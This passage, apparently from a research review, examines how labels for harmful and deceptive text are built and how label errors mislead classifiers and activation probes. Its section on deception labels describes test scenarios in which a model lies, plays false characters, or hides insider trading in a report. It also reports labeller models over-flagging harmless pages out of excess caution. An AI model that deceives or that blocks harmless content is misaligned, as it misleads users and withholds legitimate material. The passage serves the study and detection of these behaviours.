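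These labels are much more precise than labels based on an outlet's reputation, but despite the dataset's name, they measure whether a statement is true, not whether the speaker lied. A politician who misremembers an unemployment figure can get the same rating as one who invents it. A true but misleading statement may get a middling rating if the editor considers the missing context. The dataset also contains only statements that journalists thought worth checking, so it doesn't represent ordinary web text.

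Other researchers infer labels from readers' behaviour. *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (2020) uses three rules, which label a story as fake if readers' reactions to it vary widely between positive and negative, if the people who share it are strongly biased on average, or if their average credibility is low. The researchers set the threshold for each rule to the value that best reproduced the labels of a small, carefully annotated set of stories. Wang and colleagues, in *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, used reports that readers of the Chinese platform WeChat had filed against news articles, and added a component that discards the less reliable labels before training. Both methods rely on readers' responses instead of checking the facts, so an accurate article on a divisive subject could easily be mislabelled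 as fake.

### Lies written to order and lies in games

Researchers can also ask people to lie. In 2011, Ott and colleagues published a set of fake hotel reviews written by paid crowd workers, along with presumed truthful reviews from a travel website. This method leaves little doubt that the fake reviews are deceptive, since the researchers know the writers invented the experiences. But the two sets of reviews also differ in who wrote them and why, so a classifier may learn to recognise the style of a paid worker. Researchers still use the reviews, and *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tests its classifier on them.

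The main dataset in that work, Hippocorpus, consists of personal stories that its creators labelled "recalled" or "imagined". Borgese and colleagues changed these labels to "truthful" and "deceptive" when they added the dataset to their archive. This makes datasets easier to compare, but a person who invents a story because a researcher asked for one is arguably writing fiction, and the story is labelled deceptive even if it deceives nobody.

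A more direct source of labels is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray one another. For a 2020 dataset, Peskov and colleagues had players mark their own messages as truthful or as lies. These labels come closer to the definition of a lie than any described so far, because they record what the speaker believed at the time. They still depend on the players' honesty and attention, and a player who misleads an ally with a true statement may not mark it as a lie. Lying is also part of the game, so these lies may not resemble those told to a customer or an employer.

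The more recent *AVCORP* (2026) contains 5,000 utterances written by a language model instead of human players. They come from Avalon, a game in which some players hide that they are working against the group. Each deceptive utterance is labelled with the tactic it uses. These labels are more detailed than a player's yes or no, but they don't record what a human speaker believed or intended. *AVCORP* warns that the dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human deception, and it does not test whether a detector trained on the dataset works outside the game.

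### No equivalent of FineWeb

There appears to be no public corpus of general web text labelled for deception on the scale of the collections used for pretraining. The Deception Archive is probably the largest collection of deception datasets. To build it, Borgese and colleagues identified 134 datasets in published research, but they could obtain only 49, of which 41 were usable. These contain 387,995 statements in total, about an eighth of the number of web pages that GPT-4o labelled for harm in Mendu and colleagues' work. Half of the datasets have fewer than 1,500 statements. The researchers left out two review collections, from Amazon and Yelp, because they were very large.

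They also graded each dataset by how reliably anyone can know which statements are truthful:

| Basis for the labels | Datasets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear but not verifiable | 22 | The experimenters told people whether to lie, but nobody can check the individual statements |
| Directly inferred | 8 | Strong outside evidence supports the labels |
| Clear and verifiable | 7 | Anyone with the right records can check each statement |
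| Indirectly inferred | 3 | The labels rest on weaker evidence or on subjective judgement |
| Mixed | 1 | Reliability varies within the dataset |

Fabrication is the main type of deception in 30 of the 41 datasets, so there is much less material on statements that are true but misleading. The archive includes several collections of phishing emails. These emails, such as the parcel scam described earlier, are among the easier cases to label, because someone who sends a false customs notice almost always knows it is false.

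Newer collections of web text are labelled more carefully but are small. *XNote* (2026) covers posts on X that use an image in a misleading context. It keeps the 1,088 of 1,577 candidates that two researchers both labelled as deceptive. For comparison, it adds non-deceptive items from a collection of news photographs and articles. The deceptive items are therefore social media posts and the others are professional journalism, so the two classes also differ in style. The researchers judged only what the posts conveyed, so some posts labelled as deceptive may come from people who believed them.

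Developers who want labels for a whole pretraining corpus therefore have to use substitutes, such as labelling pages by outlet, as in NELA-GT, or using a harm labeller whose rubric includes some deceptive content. Mendu and colleagues' scheme classes health disinformation as Toxic, and Maini and colleagues' rubric gives conspiracy theories a severity score of 4. Neither scheme requires a judgement about whether the author was sincere, so a warning about a vaccine gets the same label whether its author is frightened of the vaccine or wants to sell a cure.

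### Labels for a model's own statements

To study deception by the model itself, researchers construct situations in which they think they know whether it is being honest. They mostly use four kinds of label:

| Source of the label | Example labelled deceptive or false | Example labelled honest or true |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | The blue whale is the smallest mammal on Earth | The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth |
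| Paired instructions | After an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, the reply begins "The blue whale is the" | After an instruction to pretend to be honest, the reply begins with the same words |
| Role-play | As a conspiracy theorist, the model claims that the government filmed the Moon landing on a set | As a helpful assistant, the model replies that the landing was real |
| Verdict of a judge model | A model trades on inside information and conceals this in its report | The model admits in its report that it used inside information |

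Factual statements are the simplest source of labels. Researchers collect short sentences whose truth they can look up and give them to the model to read. The labels are accurate, but they only record whether a sentence is true. The model hasn't asserted the sentences, and it may not have learned the facts they describe. If it has never learned which of two rivers is longer, a false sentence about their lengths doesn't contradict anything it has learned.

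Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used paired instructions for their probe, keeping the reply the same and changing only the instruction before it. The label therefore records which instruction was in the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

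The wording of the instruction determines what "deceptive" means in such a dataset. Besides the general instruction to be deceptive, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 23 instruction pairs for specific behaviours. Sixteen cover types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and partial truths, and the other seven are controls without deception. Another 34 pairs change only how the contrast between honesty and dishonesty is expressed, for example as a role or as an identity. A probe trained on the white-lie pair and one trained on the concealment pair both learn from "deception labels", but the labels mark different behaviours.

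In role-play, the model writes the false statements itself. Von Klinski and colleagues created 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five come from the real world, such as an astrologer and a flat-earther, five from fiction, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each character has about 100 yes-or-no questions. Three models answered every question twice, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

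The researchers developed the questions in a loop. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed questions, the models answered them, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the assistant's answer was correct and the character's answer clearly wrong. Claude then examined the failures and revised the questions or the description of the character. It was not allowed to tell the model how to answer or what the character believed about the facts in question. The researchers kept a question only if all three models passed, and one researcher then checked the results by hand.

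Von Klinski and colleagues label a model's false answers as lies even when it is playing a character, such as a flat-earther, at a user's request. On the traditional definition, the model is not lying in this case, just as an actor who delivers a false line is not lying. The paper instead defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the *default belief*, the answer the model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish the default belief, they sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the assistant gets it wrong. They argue that a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. Detecting all such answers is a sensible goal for a safety tool, but because the dataset labels acting as lying, it is a poor guide to whether a probe can tell the two apart.

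The design shares another weakness with paired instructions. Every false answer follows a character description and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone. To prevent this, the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the character description. A probe can no longer predict the label from the prompt, but the true answer is now off-policy text because the model did not write it while playing that character.

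MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, also compares two answers but doesn't ask the model to play a character. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes each example as including one prompt that pressures the model to lie and another that asks what it believes. If the two answers contradict each other, the label comes much closer to identifying a lie in Fallis's sense, provided the model answered the second prompt sincerely.

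When there is no simple fact to compare with an answer, researchers can use a judge model, which reads a transcript and labels whether the tested model deceived anyone. GPT-4o did this for most of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test data. The label is a judgement based on the visible text, so researchers need some way to check it. *DECOR* (2026) reports that the original DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for testing deception, was labelled only by a judge model. For *DECOR*, two experts independently labelled 600 scenarios, assessing the model's written reasoning and final response separately. They looked for invented facts, omitted risks and vague wording that hides a problem.

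Specialists following a detailed protocol agreed on 94% of the reasoning texts and 92% of the responses, but on only 78% of the responses about education. The written reasoning can help, because it may include a plan to leave out a risk. But it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and an intention to deceive may never appear in it.

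## How often the labels are wrong

Researchers measure how often a labeller is wrong by having a more careful judge relabel a sample of the same texts and counting the disagreements. Few such audits seem to have been published for the labellers used on pretraining text. The most informative one, by Minder and colleagues, tests the SafeLM classifier, which Maini and colleagues released with *Safety Pretraining*.

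### An audit of the SafeLM classifier

Minder and colleagues removed duplicates from their part of Dolma 3 before scoring it. The classifier gave 77.4% of the documents a severity score of 0, 9.7% a score of 1 and 8.2% a score of 2. The remaining 4.7% scored 3 or more, which the researchers treated as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, rescore 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5 and another 1,000 that it had scored 3 or 4.

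| Classifier's score | Share of all documents | What Opus did with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | Lowered 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | Lowered 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | Confirmed 2.7% as severe and gave 61% a 0 or 1 |

A document whose score was lowered from 3 no longer counts as harmful, but one lowered from 4 or 5 may still count. By these figures, Opus would give a score of 3 or more to between 10% and 38% of the documents that Minder and colleagues treated as harmful, depending on how far the scores of 4 and 5 fell.

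Typical false positives were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web domain), piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, safety data sheets and source code. Some of these look like harmful text. A WHOIS record may contain a name and address, and private personal data scores 5 on the rubric. A safety data sheet describes poisons and burns. The classifier's training data probably included few such pages, since its examples of unsafe text came largely from message boards, comments and machine-written hate speech.

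The second judge is also a language model, so the audit measures disagreement between two automatic labellers. Opus may be too lenient, but it would have to be wrong about nearly half of the sample for half of the score-5 documents to be truly severe. The 2.7% figure is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most of these labels are too high.

The audit provides much less information about missed harm. Of the 1,000 documents that the classifier scored 3 or 4, Opus raised only 3 to severe, so the classifier rarely underestimates documents it has flagged. But nobody checked the 95.3% of documents that scored below 3. If 1% of those deserved a 3 or more, the classifier would have missed between a third and two-thirds of all the harmful documents. If a judge had read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged documents and found no harmful ones, the researchers could have been 95% confident that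 less than about 0.3% of unflagged documents were harmful.

Minder and colleagues knowingly accepted low precision. In their main method, another model adds a short reflection to each flagged document, so a false alarm only puts an unnecessary comment in harmless text. They also trained a comparison model that learned nothing from the flagged documents, so each false alarm deprived it of harmless training text.

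### How rare classes produce false alarms

A labeller can be right about nearly all pages and still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Let *b* be the base rate of harmful text, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose 1% of pages are harmful, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Among 10,000 pages, 100 are harmful and the labeller flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless pages, which is 198. Of the 288 flagged pages, 31% are harmful. If one page in a thousand were harmful instead, 4% of the pages flagged by the same labeller would be harmful.

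Better recall hardly improves precision here. If the labeller found all 100 harmful pages, precision would rise from 31% to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would instead raise it to 48%.

The SafeLM audit fits this pattern. The classifier gave a 5 to 1.0% of documents, and Opus rejected nearly all of those scores, so the false-alarm rate for severe content was about 1%. Precision was still only 2.7%, because the severe documents it found were only about 1 in 3,700 of the corpus.

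False-alarm rates also vary between datasets. Mendu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o labeller on OpenAI's moderation set, where 522 of the 1,680 texts are toxic. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 16% of the non-toxic texts. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it flagged only 2.1–4.1% of all pages, toxic or not. The moderation set probably contains more borderline material than the web.

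Labelling errors also affect estimates of the base rate, because the 2.1–4.1% figures are the share of pages labelled toxic, which can differ from the share that are toxic. If a labeller with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a share *s* of the corpus, the true base rate is (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). For C4, where *s* is 2.1%, and with the 79% recall that GPT-4o reached on the expert-labelled pages, the true rate would be 2.7% if there were no false alarms, 1.4% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and 0.1% if it were 2%. A small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

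### Comparing labellers with one another

Maini and colleagues compared several labellers on pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The table shows how many of those pages each labeller found at two cutoffs, along with its F1 score averaged over the six severity levels. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for screening what users and chatbots write, returns only "safe" or "unsafe", as does the profanity checker.

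| Labeller | Recall at 1 or higher | Recall at 3 or higher | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | n/a |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 26% | n/a |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 90% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Released student (SafeLM) | 89% | 66% | 0.45 |
| Smaller student and Qwen combined | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

A labeller can raise its recall by flagging too much. LLaMA 3.1-8B had the best recall at the higher cutoff, but it was also among the models that gave high scores to many harmless pages. Maini and colleagues do not report precision for either cutoff, so the comparison could not have revealed the problem that the SafeLM audit later found.

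Llama Guard's low recall partly reflects a different definition of harm. This test counts a page with a mild swear word as unsafe if it scores 1, whereas Llama Guard is designed to catch serious risks. Mendu and colleagues measured 81% recall and 56% precision for the same model on OpenAI's moderation set. A labeller's error rate therefore depends on both the texts and the rubric used to judge it.

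Three examples from Maini and colleagues illustrate over-scoring. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student who built robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article opens with a joke about the end of the world and a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a description of rainfall forecasts for a valley in Canada, citing financial advice and harmful activity. The smallest Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for young children, citing illegal activity.

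The sunglasses article contains words that could mislead a labeller that took the joke literally, but the Christmas page has nothing that obviously suggests a crime, so a developer could not have predicted the error from its vocabulary. The researchers chose these examples because they were failures, so the examples do not show how common each type is. The researchers attribute the errors to excessive caution in the models, which would also explain why the Llama models gave 4s and 5s to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human annotators had scored 0.

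Filters for text quality don't reliably catch what harm filters miss. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier trained to prefer text like that in OpenWebText, an older collection of web pages, removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other filters had labelled harmful.

### Reports of harm and what readers would keep

HarmFormer's false alarms come mostly from pages that report hateful statements. Much of this problem starts with GPT-4o, which labelled its training data. On Mendu and colleagues' expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sexual content, but only 0.73 and 0.61 for hate and violence.

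HarmFormer, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels, found 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic for hate and violence. If the two models' misses compound, HarmFormer finds about a quarter of the pages that experts would label this way (0.61 × 0.44 ≈ 0.27), plus any it catches that GPT-4o missed. For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer's precision was 0.88 against GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o's own precision against the experts' labels was 0.59. The second figure is rough because the expert set contains only 12 toxic pages of this kind.

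In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filter decisions with human readers' decisions. They took sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a regional origin and ran seven systems on them. Four were pretraining filters: a list of slurs, the list of sexual terms used for C4, the Jigsaw-trained classifier used for the Dolma collection, and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. The other three were *guardrails*, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

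Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen as one of the most compelling characters in a story.

These percentages overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The readers also judged whether sentences were offensive, not whether a training corpus should include them, and someone can find a sentence offensive and still think it should be included. Even so, the result is consistent with the SafeLM audit, and here the second judgements came from people.

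The systems often disagreed with one another as well. Researchers usually measure this with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. The simple list of sexual terms had a kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so it agreed with these two 8-billion-parameter models better than Llama Guard did.

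Stranisci and colleagues also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters are not designed to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or as misrepresenting a group, the kind of content three of the filters are meant to catch. These may be misses by the filters or false alarms by MD-Judge. The readers rejected most guardrail flags in their sample, so the counts are a poor measure of missed harm.

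### Dialect and identity terms

Some labelling errors affect certain groups of writers more than others. The best-known case involves African American English, which has its own regular grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts early evidence from Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that features of this dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

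Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias with all five. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a toxicity classifier using a method that discouraged reliance on features that reveal dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and hardly affected the detection of hate speech, which means a good deal of the error was avoidable.

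Labellers still in use have similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios compare average scores, so they don't show how many harmless texts a given threshold would flag.

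*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods for filtering pretraining corpora and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English. Filtering C4 with a word list reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of documents identified as African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

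However, the dialect labels came from an automatic classifier that also made many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts above 0.9 were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some of the gap between 8% and 37% may therefore come from song lyrics and spam with explicit words rather than everyday speech.

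Words for social groups can mislead a labeller in much the same way. If a term such as "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the term itself as a sign of abuse. Stranisci and colleagues looked for this effect in 72,659 sentences that at least one of their filters had flagged. The table shows how often five of the filters flagged sentences that mention cisgender or transgender people.

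| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |

The list of slurs is an exception because it doesn't include vocabulary about transgender people. The gap was even larger for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of mentions of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A higher flag rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because if pornographic sites use one group's name more often, a perfect labeller would also flag more sentences that mention it. But human readers preferred to keep most of the flagged sentences, so bias is the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

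Researchers call errors like these *feature-dependent noise*, because their rate depends on properties of the text such as dialect, profanity or the mention of a group. With *class-conditional noise*, the rate would depend only on whether the text was truly harmful. That fits the evidence poorly, since safety data sheets, news reports and song lyrics all seem to be wrongly labelled harmful unusually often. The difference matters because probes can learn a systematic mistake as if it were part of the concept.

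### How far people agree

An audit also needs reliable reference labels, and people often disagree about harm. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' study gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both chose to keep most sentences. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Mendu and colleagues' two experts agreed more, scoring 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Each had more than five years of experience, and they worked from detailed guidelines that they refined after discussing their disagreements.

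Agreement also depends on the question. Three native speakers of African American English labelled texts for Deas and colleagues. Their kappa was 0.75 on whether a text contained features of the dialect, 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written it, and 0.19 on whether a language model could appropriately generate it. On whether the text presented a harmful stereotype, their kappa was −0.02, no better than chance. All three had studied linguistics, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

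The disagreements also don't simply average out across annotators. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. In 2019, they had found that annotators called tweets offensive significantly less often if they knew the likely dialect. If annotators without that information supply the reference labels, an audit will count a labeller that shares their bias as accurate and may count a fairer one as wrong.

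## What label errors do to a probe in theory

How much label errors mislead a probe depends less on their number than on whether they follow some property of the text, such as profanity. A probe can find the right direction even if most of the flagged texts are harmless, but a minority of wrong labels can lead it to the wrong direction if they follow such a property.

### Random errors shrink the signal

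Suppose a labeller flags some texts in a collection as harmful. A fraction *a* of the flagged texts are actually harmless, and a fraction *b* of the unflagged texts are actually harmful. Suppose also that the errors are random within each class, so that the harmless texts flagged by mistake resemble harmless texts in general, and the harmful texts the labeller misses resemble harmful texts in general.

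Let μ₊ be the average activation over truly harmful texts and μ₋ the average over truly harmless ones. Each set is a mixture of the two classes, so the averages are

flagged: (1 − *a*)μ₊ + *a*μ₋

unflagged: *b*μ₊ + (1 − *b*)μ₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − *a* − *b*)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The difference in means is shorter than it would be with perfect labels, but it points the same way. It is zero only when *a* + *b* = 1, because the two sets then contain the same share of harmful texts.

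AUROC shrinks by the same factor, as Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved. Let *A* be a probe's AUROC on the true labels. On the weak labels, the comparison is between a random flagged text and a random unflagged one, so there are four cases:

| Flagged text | Unflagged text | Probability of this pair | Chance that the flagged text scores higher |
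|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Harmless | Harmful | *ab* | 1 − *A* |
| Harmful | Harmful | (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |
| Harmless | Harmless | *a*(1 − *b*) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting one half gives

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − ½)

Opus lowered 61% of the SafeLM classifier's score-5 documents to 0 or 1. With *a* = 0.61 and an assumed *b* of 0.01, the factor is 0.38, so a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.45, or about 0.67. Even a perfect probe would measure only 0.69. A researcher who didn't know the error rates might conclude that the model barely represents harm. If only the 2.7% of documents that Opus confirmed as severe count as harmful, *a* is 0.973 and a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.51.

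When harm is rare, a labeller that is nearly always right can still shrink the signal substantially. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, the labeller is wrong about only 2% of pages, but *a* is 0.69 and *b* is 0.001, so the factor is 0.31. This is very close to the labeller's precision, because the precision is 1 − *a* and *b* is close to zero.

A researcher who knows *a* and *b* can undo the shrinkage by dividing by the factor. Menon and colleagues show that these two numbers generally can't be worked out from the weak labels alone, so someone has to check a sample of both sets by hand. Random errors also make the direction harder to estimate. With a factor of 0.38, the difference in means is 38% as long but the sampling error is about as large as before, so the researcher needs roughly seven times as many texts for the same accuracy (1 / 0.38² ≈ 6.9). *Learning Only from Relevant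 Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), which trains a classifier from a keyword list, gives a bound on the estimation error that is divided by the same factor, so a factor of 0.38 makes the bound 2.6 times as large.

Random errors affect most other measures less neatly. Suppose a probe catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 1% of harmless ones. With the same *a* and *b*, it would flag 32% of the labeller's flagged set (0.39 × 80% + 0.61 × 1%) and 1.8% of the unflagged set. It would appear to miss two-thirds of harmful texts and to raise nearly twice as many false alarms as it really does. A researcher who chose the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of the unflagged set would set it too high.

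The guarantee about direction also applies to the difference in means but not to every linear probe. Researchers often fit probes by logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss. In 2008, Long and Servedio showed that a linear classifier trained with such a loss can do no better than guessing on some datasets, even if the label errors are completely random.

### Errors that follow profanity

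The audits suggest that real labelling errors depend on features of the text. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that the usual models of random noise don't fit weak labels, because a word list or a classifier gives the same text the same label every time. A labeller that has learned to associate swearing with harm will make most of its false alarms on texts that contain swearing and most of its misses on texts that don't.

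The following example uses invented numbers and has four equally common kinds of text. The labeller is always right about the first and last kinds and mislabels 60% of the text in the other two.

| Kind of text | Example | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and profane | Threat full of swear words | 250 | 250 |
| Harmful and polite | Parcel scam email | 250 | 100 |
| Harmless and profane | Song lyric | 250 | 150 |
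| Harmless and polite | Recipe | 250 | 0 |

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for profane texts and 0 for polite ones. Suppose also that profanity is equally common in harmful and harmless texts. With true labels, the difference in means between the two classes is then (1, 0), which reflects only harm.

With the weak labels, 350 of the 500 flagged texts are harmful and 400 are profane, so their average is (0.7, 0.8). The average of the unflagged texts is (0.3, 0.2). The difference is

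(0.7, 0.8) − (0.3, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.6)

Here *a* and *b* are both 0.3. Random errors at those rates would have given (0.4, 0), which is short but points in the harm direction. The errors that follow profanity leave the same harm component but add a larger profanity component, so the direction is 56 degrees from harm and closer to profanity than to harm.

More data doesn't correct the effect of these label errors. If the labeller is wrong about a share *e* of the two difficult kinds of text, the difference in means approaches (1 − *e*, *e*) as the collection grows. With *e* = 0.6, a million texts would give a very precise estimate of (0.4, 0.6) instead of the (1, 0) that correct labels would give.

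A more flexible classifier doesn't repair it either. For a given text, let η be the probability that it is truly harmful, ρ₊ the chance that the labeller misses it if it is harmful, and ρ₋ the chance that the labeller flags it if it is harmless. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), the chance that the text ends up flagged is

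(1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η)

For the scam email, η is 1 and ρ₊ is 0.6, so the chance of a harmful weak label is 0.4. For the song lyric, η is 0 and ρ₋ is 0.6, so the chance is 0.6. A classifier that predicted the weak labels perfectly would therefore rank the lyric as more harmful than the scam.

The same 2016 paper identifies some text-dependent errors that do less damage. If the labeller is equally likely to be wrong about a given text whichever class it belongs to, and that likelihood is always below one half, the best yes-or-no classifier for the weak labels is also the best one for the true labels. The ranking of texts can still change, but the paper guarantees the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, under further conditions, mainly that the labeller makes most of its errors on texts that are truly ambiguous.

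Neither guarantee is much help here, because both assume a classifier flexible enough to fit any pattern, which a linear probe is not. The SafeLM errors also don't look like borderline cases, since a careful reader would see that a safety data sheet or a WHOIS record is harmless. Later work has not solved this problem. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best AUROC that any classifier could reach from unreliable labels, but its method does not cover errors that depend on the text in arbitrary ways.

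### Testing with the same labeller

Researchers normally test a probe on texts that it did not see in training. This reveals whether the probe has memorised its training texts, but if the same labeller also labelled the test texts, they contain the same errors. In the profanity example, the two directions get these AUROCs:

| Direction | AUROC on weak labels | AUROC on true labels |
|---|---|---|
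| Harm only (1, 0) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Tilted towards profanity (0.4, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The perfect probe scores lower because the test counts every disagreement with a wrong label as an error. Giving high scores to the flagged song lyrics raises the tilted probe's result. A researcher who chose between them by their scores on the weak labels would pick the worse probe and think 0.90 was a good result.

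A small number of careful labels would expose the problem. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts labelled by hand, the sampling error of the AUROC is about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.75 from 1.00. Comparing scores by group also helps. If polite scams score below profane song lyrics, the probe is responding to profanity. But this check requires the researcher to suspect profanity first, and in other cases the misleading property may be harder to guess, as with the deception probes that respond to a text's topic.

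### Combining several labellers

If one labeller is unreliable, a developer can use several and compare their votes. Ratner and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called *data programming*, in 2016 and later built it into a system called Snorkel. People write rules or supply existing classifiers, each of which can vote on a text or abstain. A statistical model estimates each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree, without any true labels. It then combines the votes into a probability for each text, and the developer trains a classifier on these probabilities.

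*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an analyst searching television news for interviews with the American politician Bernie Sanders. One labeller could be a face recogniser and another could search the captions for his name. The name is good evidence of an interview, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because people rarely repeat a guest's name after introducing him. The caption search should therefore abstain when it doesn't find the name.

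Fu and colleagues also found a simple way to calculate labellers' accuracies, using three labellers at a time. Each vote and each true label is +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless. Multiplying a vote by the true label gives +1 if the vote is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average of this product, *m*, is twice the labeller's accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.9 gives *m* = 0.8 and guessing gives *m* = 0.

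Nobody knows the true labels, so nobody can calculate *m* directly. But multiplying two labellers' votes together gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, and anyone can observe that. If the labellers make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is *m*₁*m*₂, because the true label appears twice and cancels out. Three labellers give three such equations, and the solution for the first labeller is

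*m*₁ = √(*m*₁*m*₂ × *m*₁*m*₃ / *m*₂*m*₃)

Suppose labellers A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which the developer doesn't know. A and B agree on 74% of texts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. A square root can be positive or negative, so the developer must also assume that the labellers do better than guessing.

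The independence assumption does most of the work. Suppose B and C now make many of the same mistakes, and are both wrong on 15% of texts instead of the 6% expected by chance. Their individual accuracies haven't changed, but they now agree on 80% of texts, and the formula gives very different results:

| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
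|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

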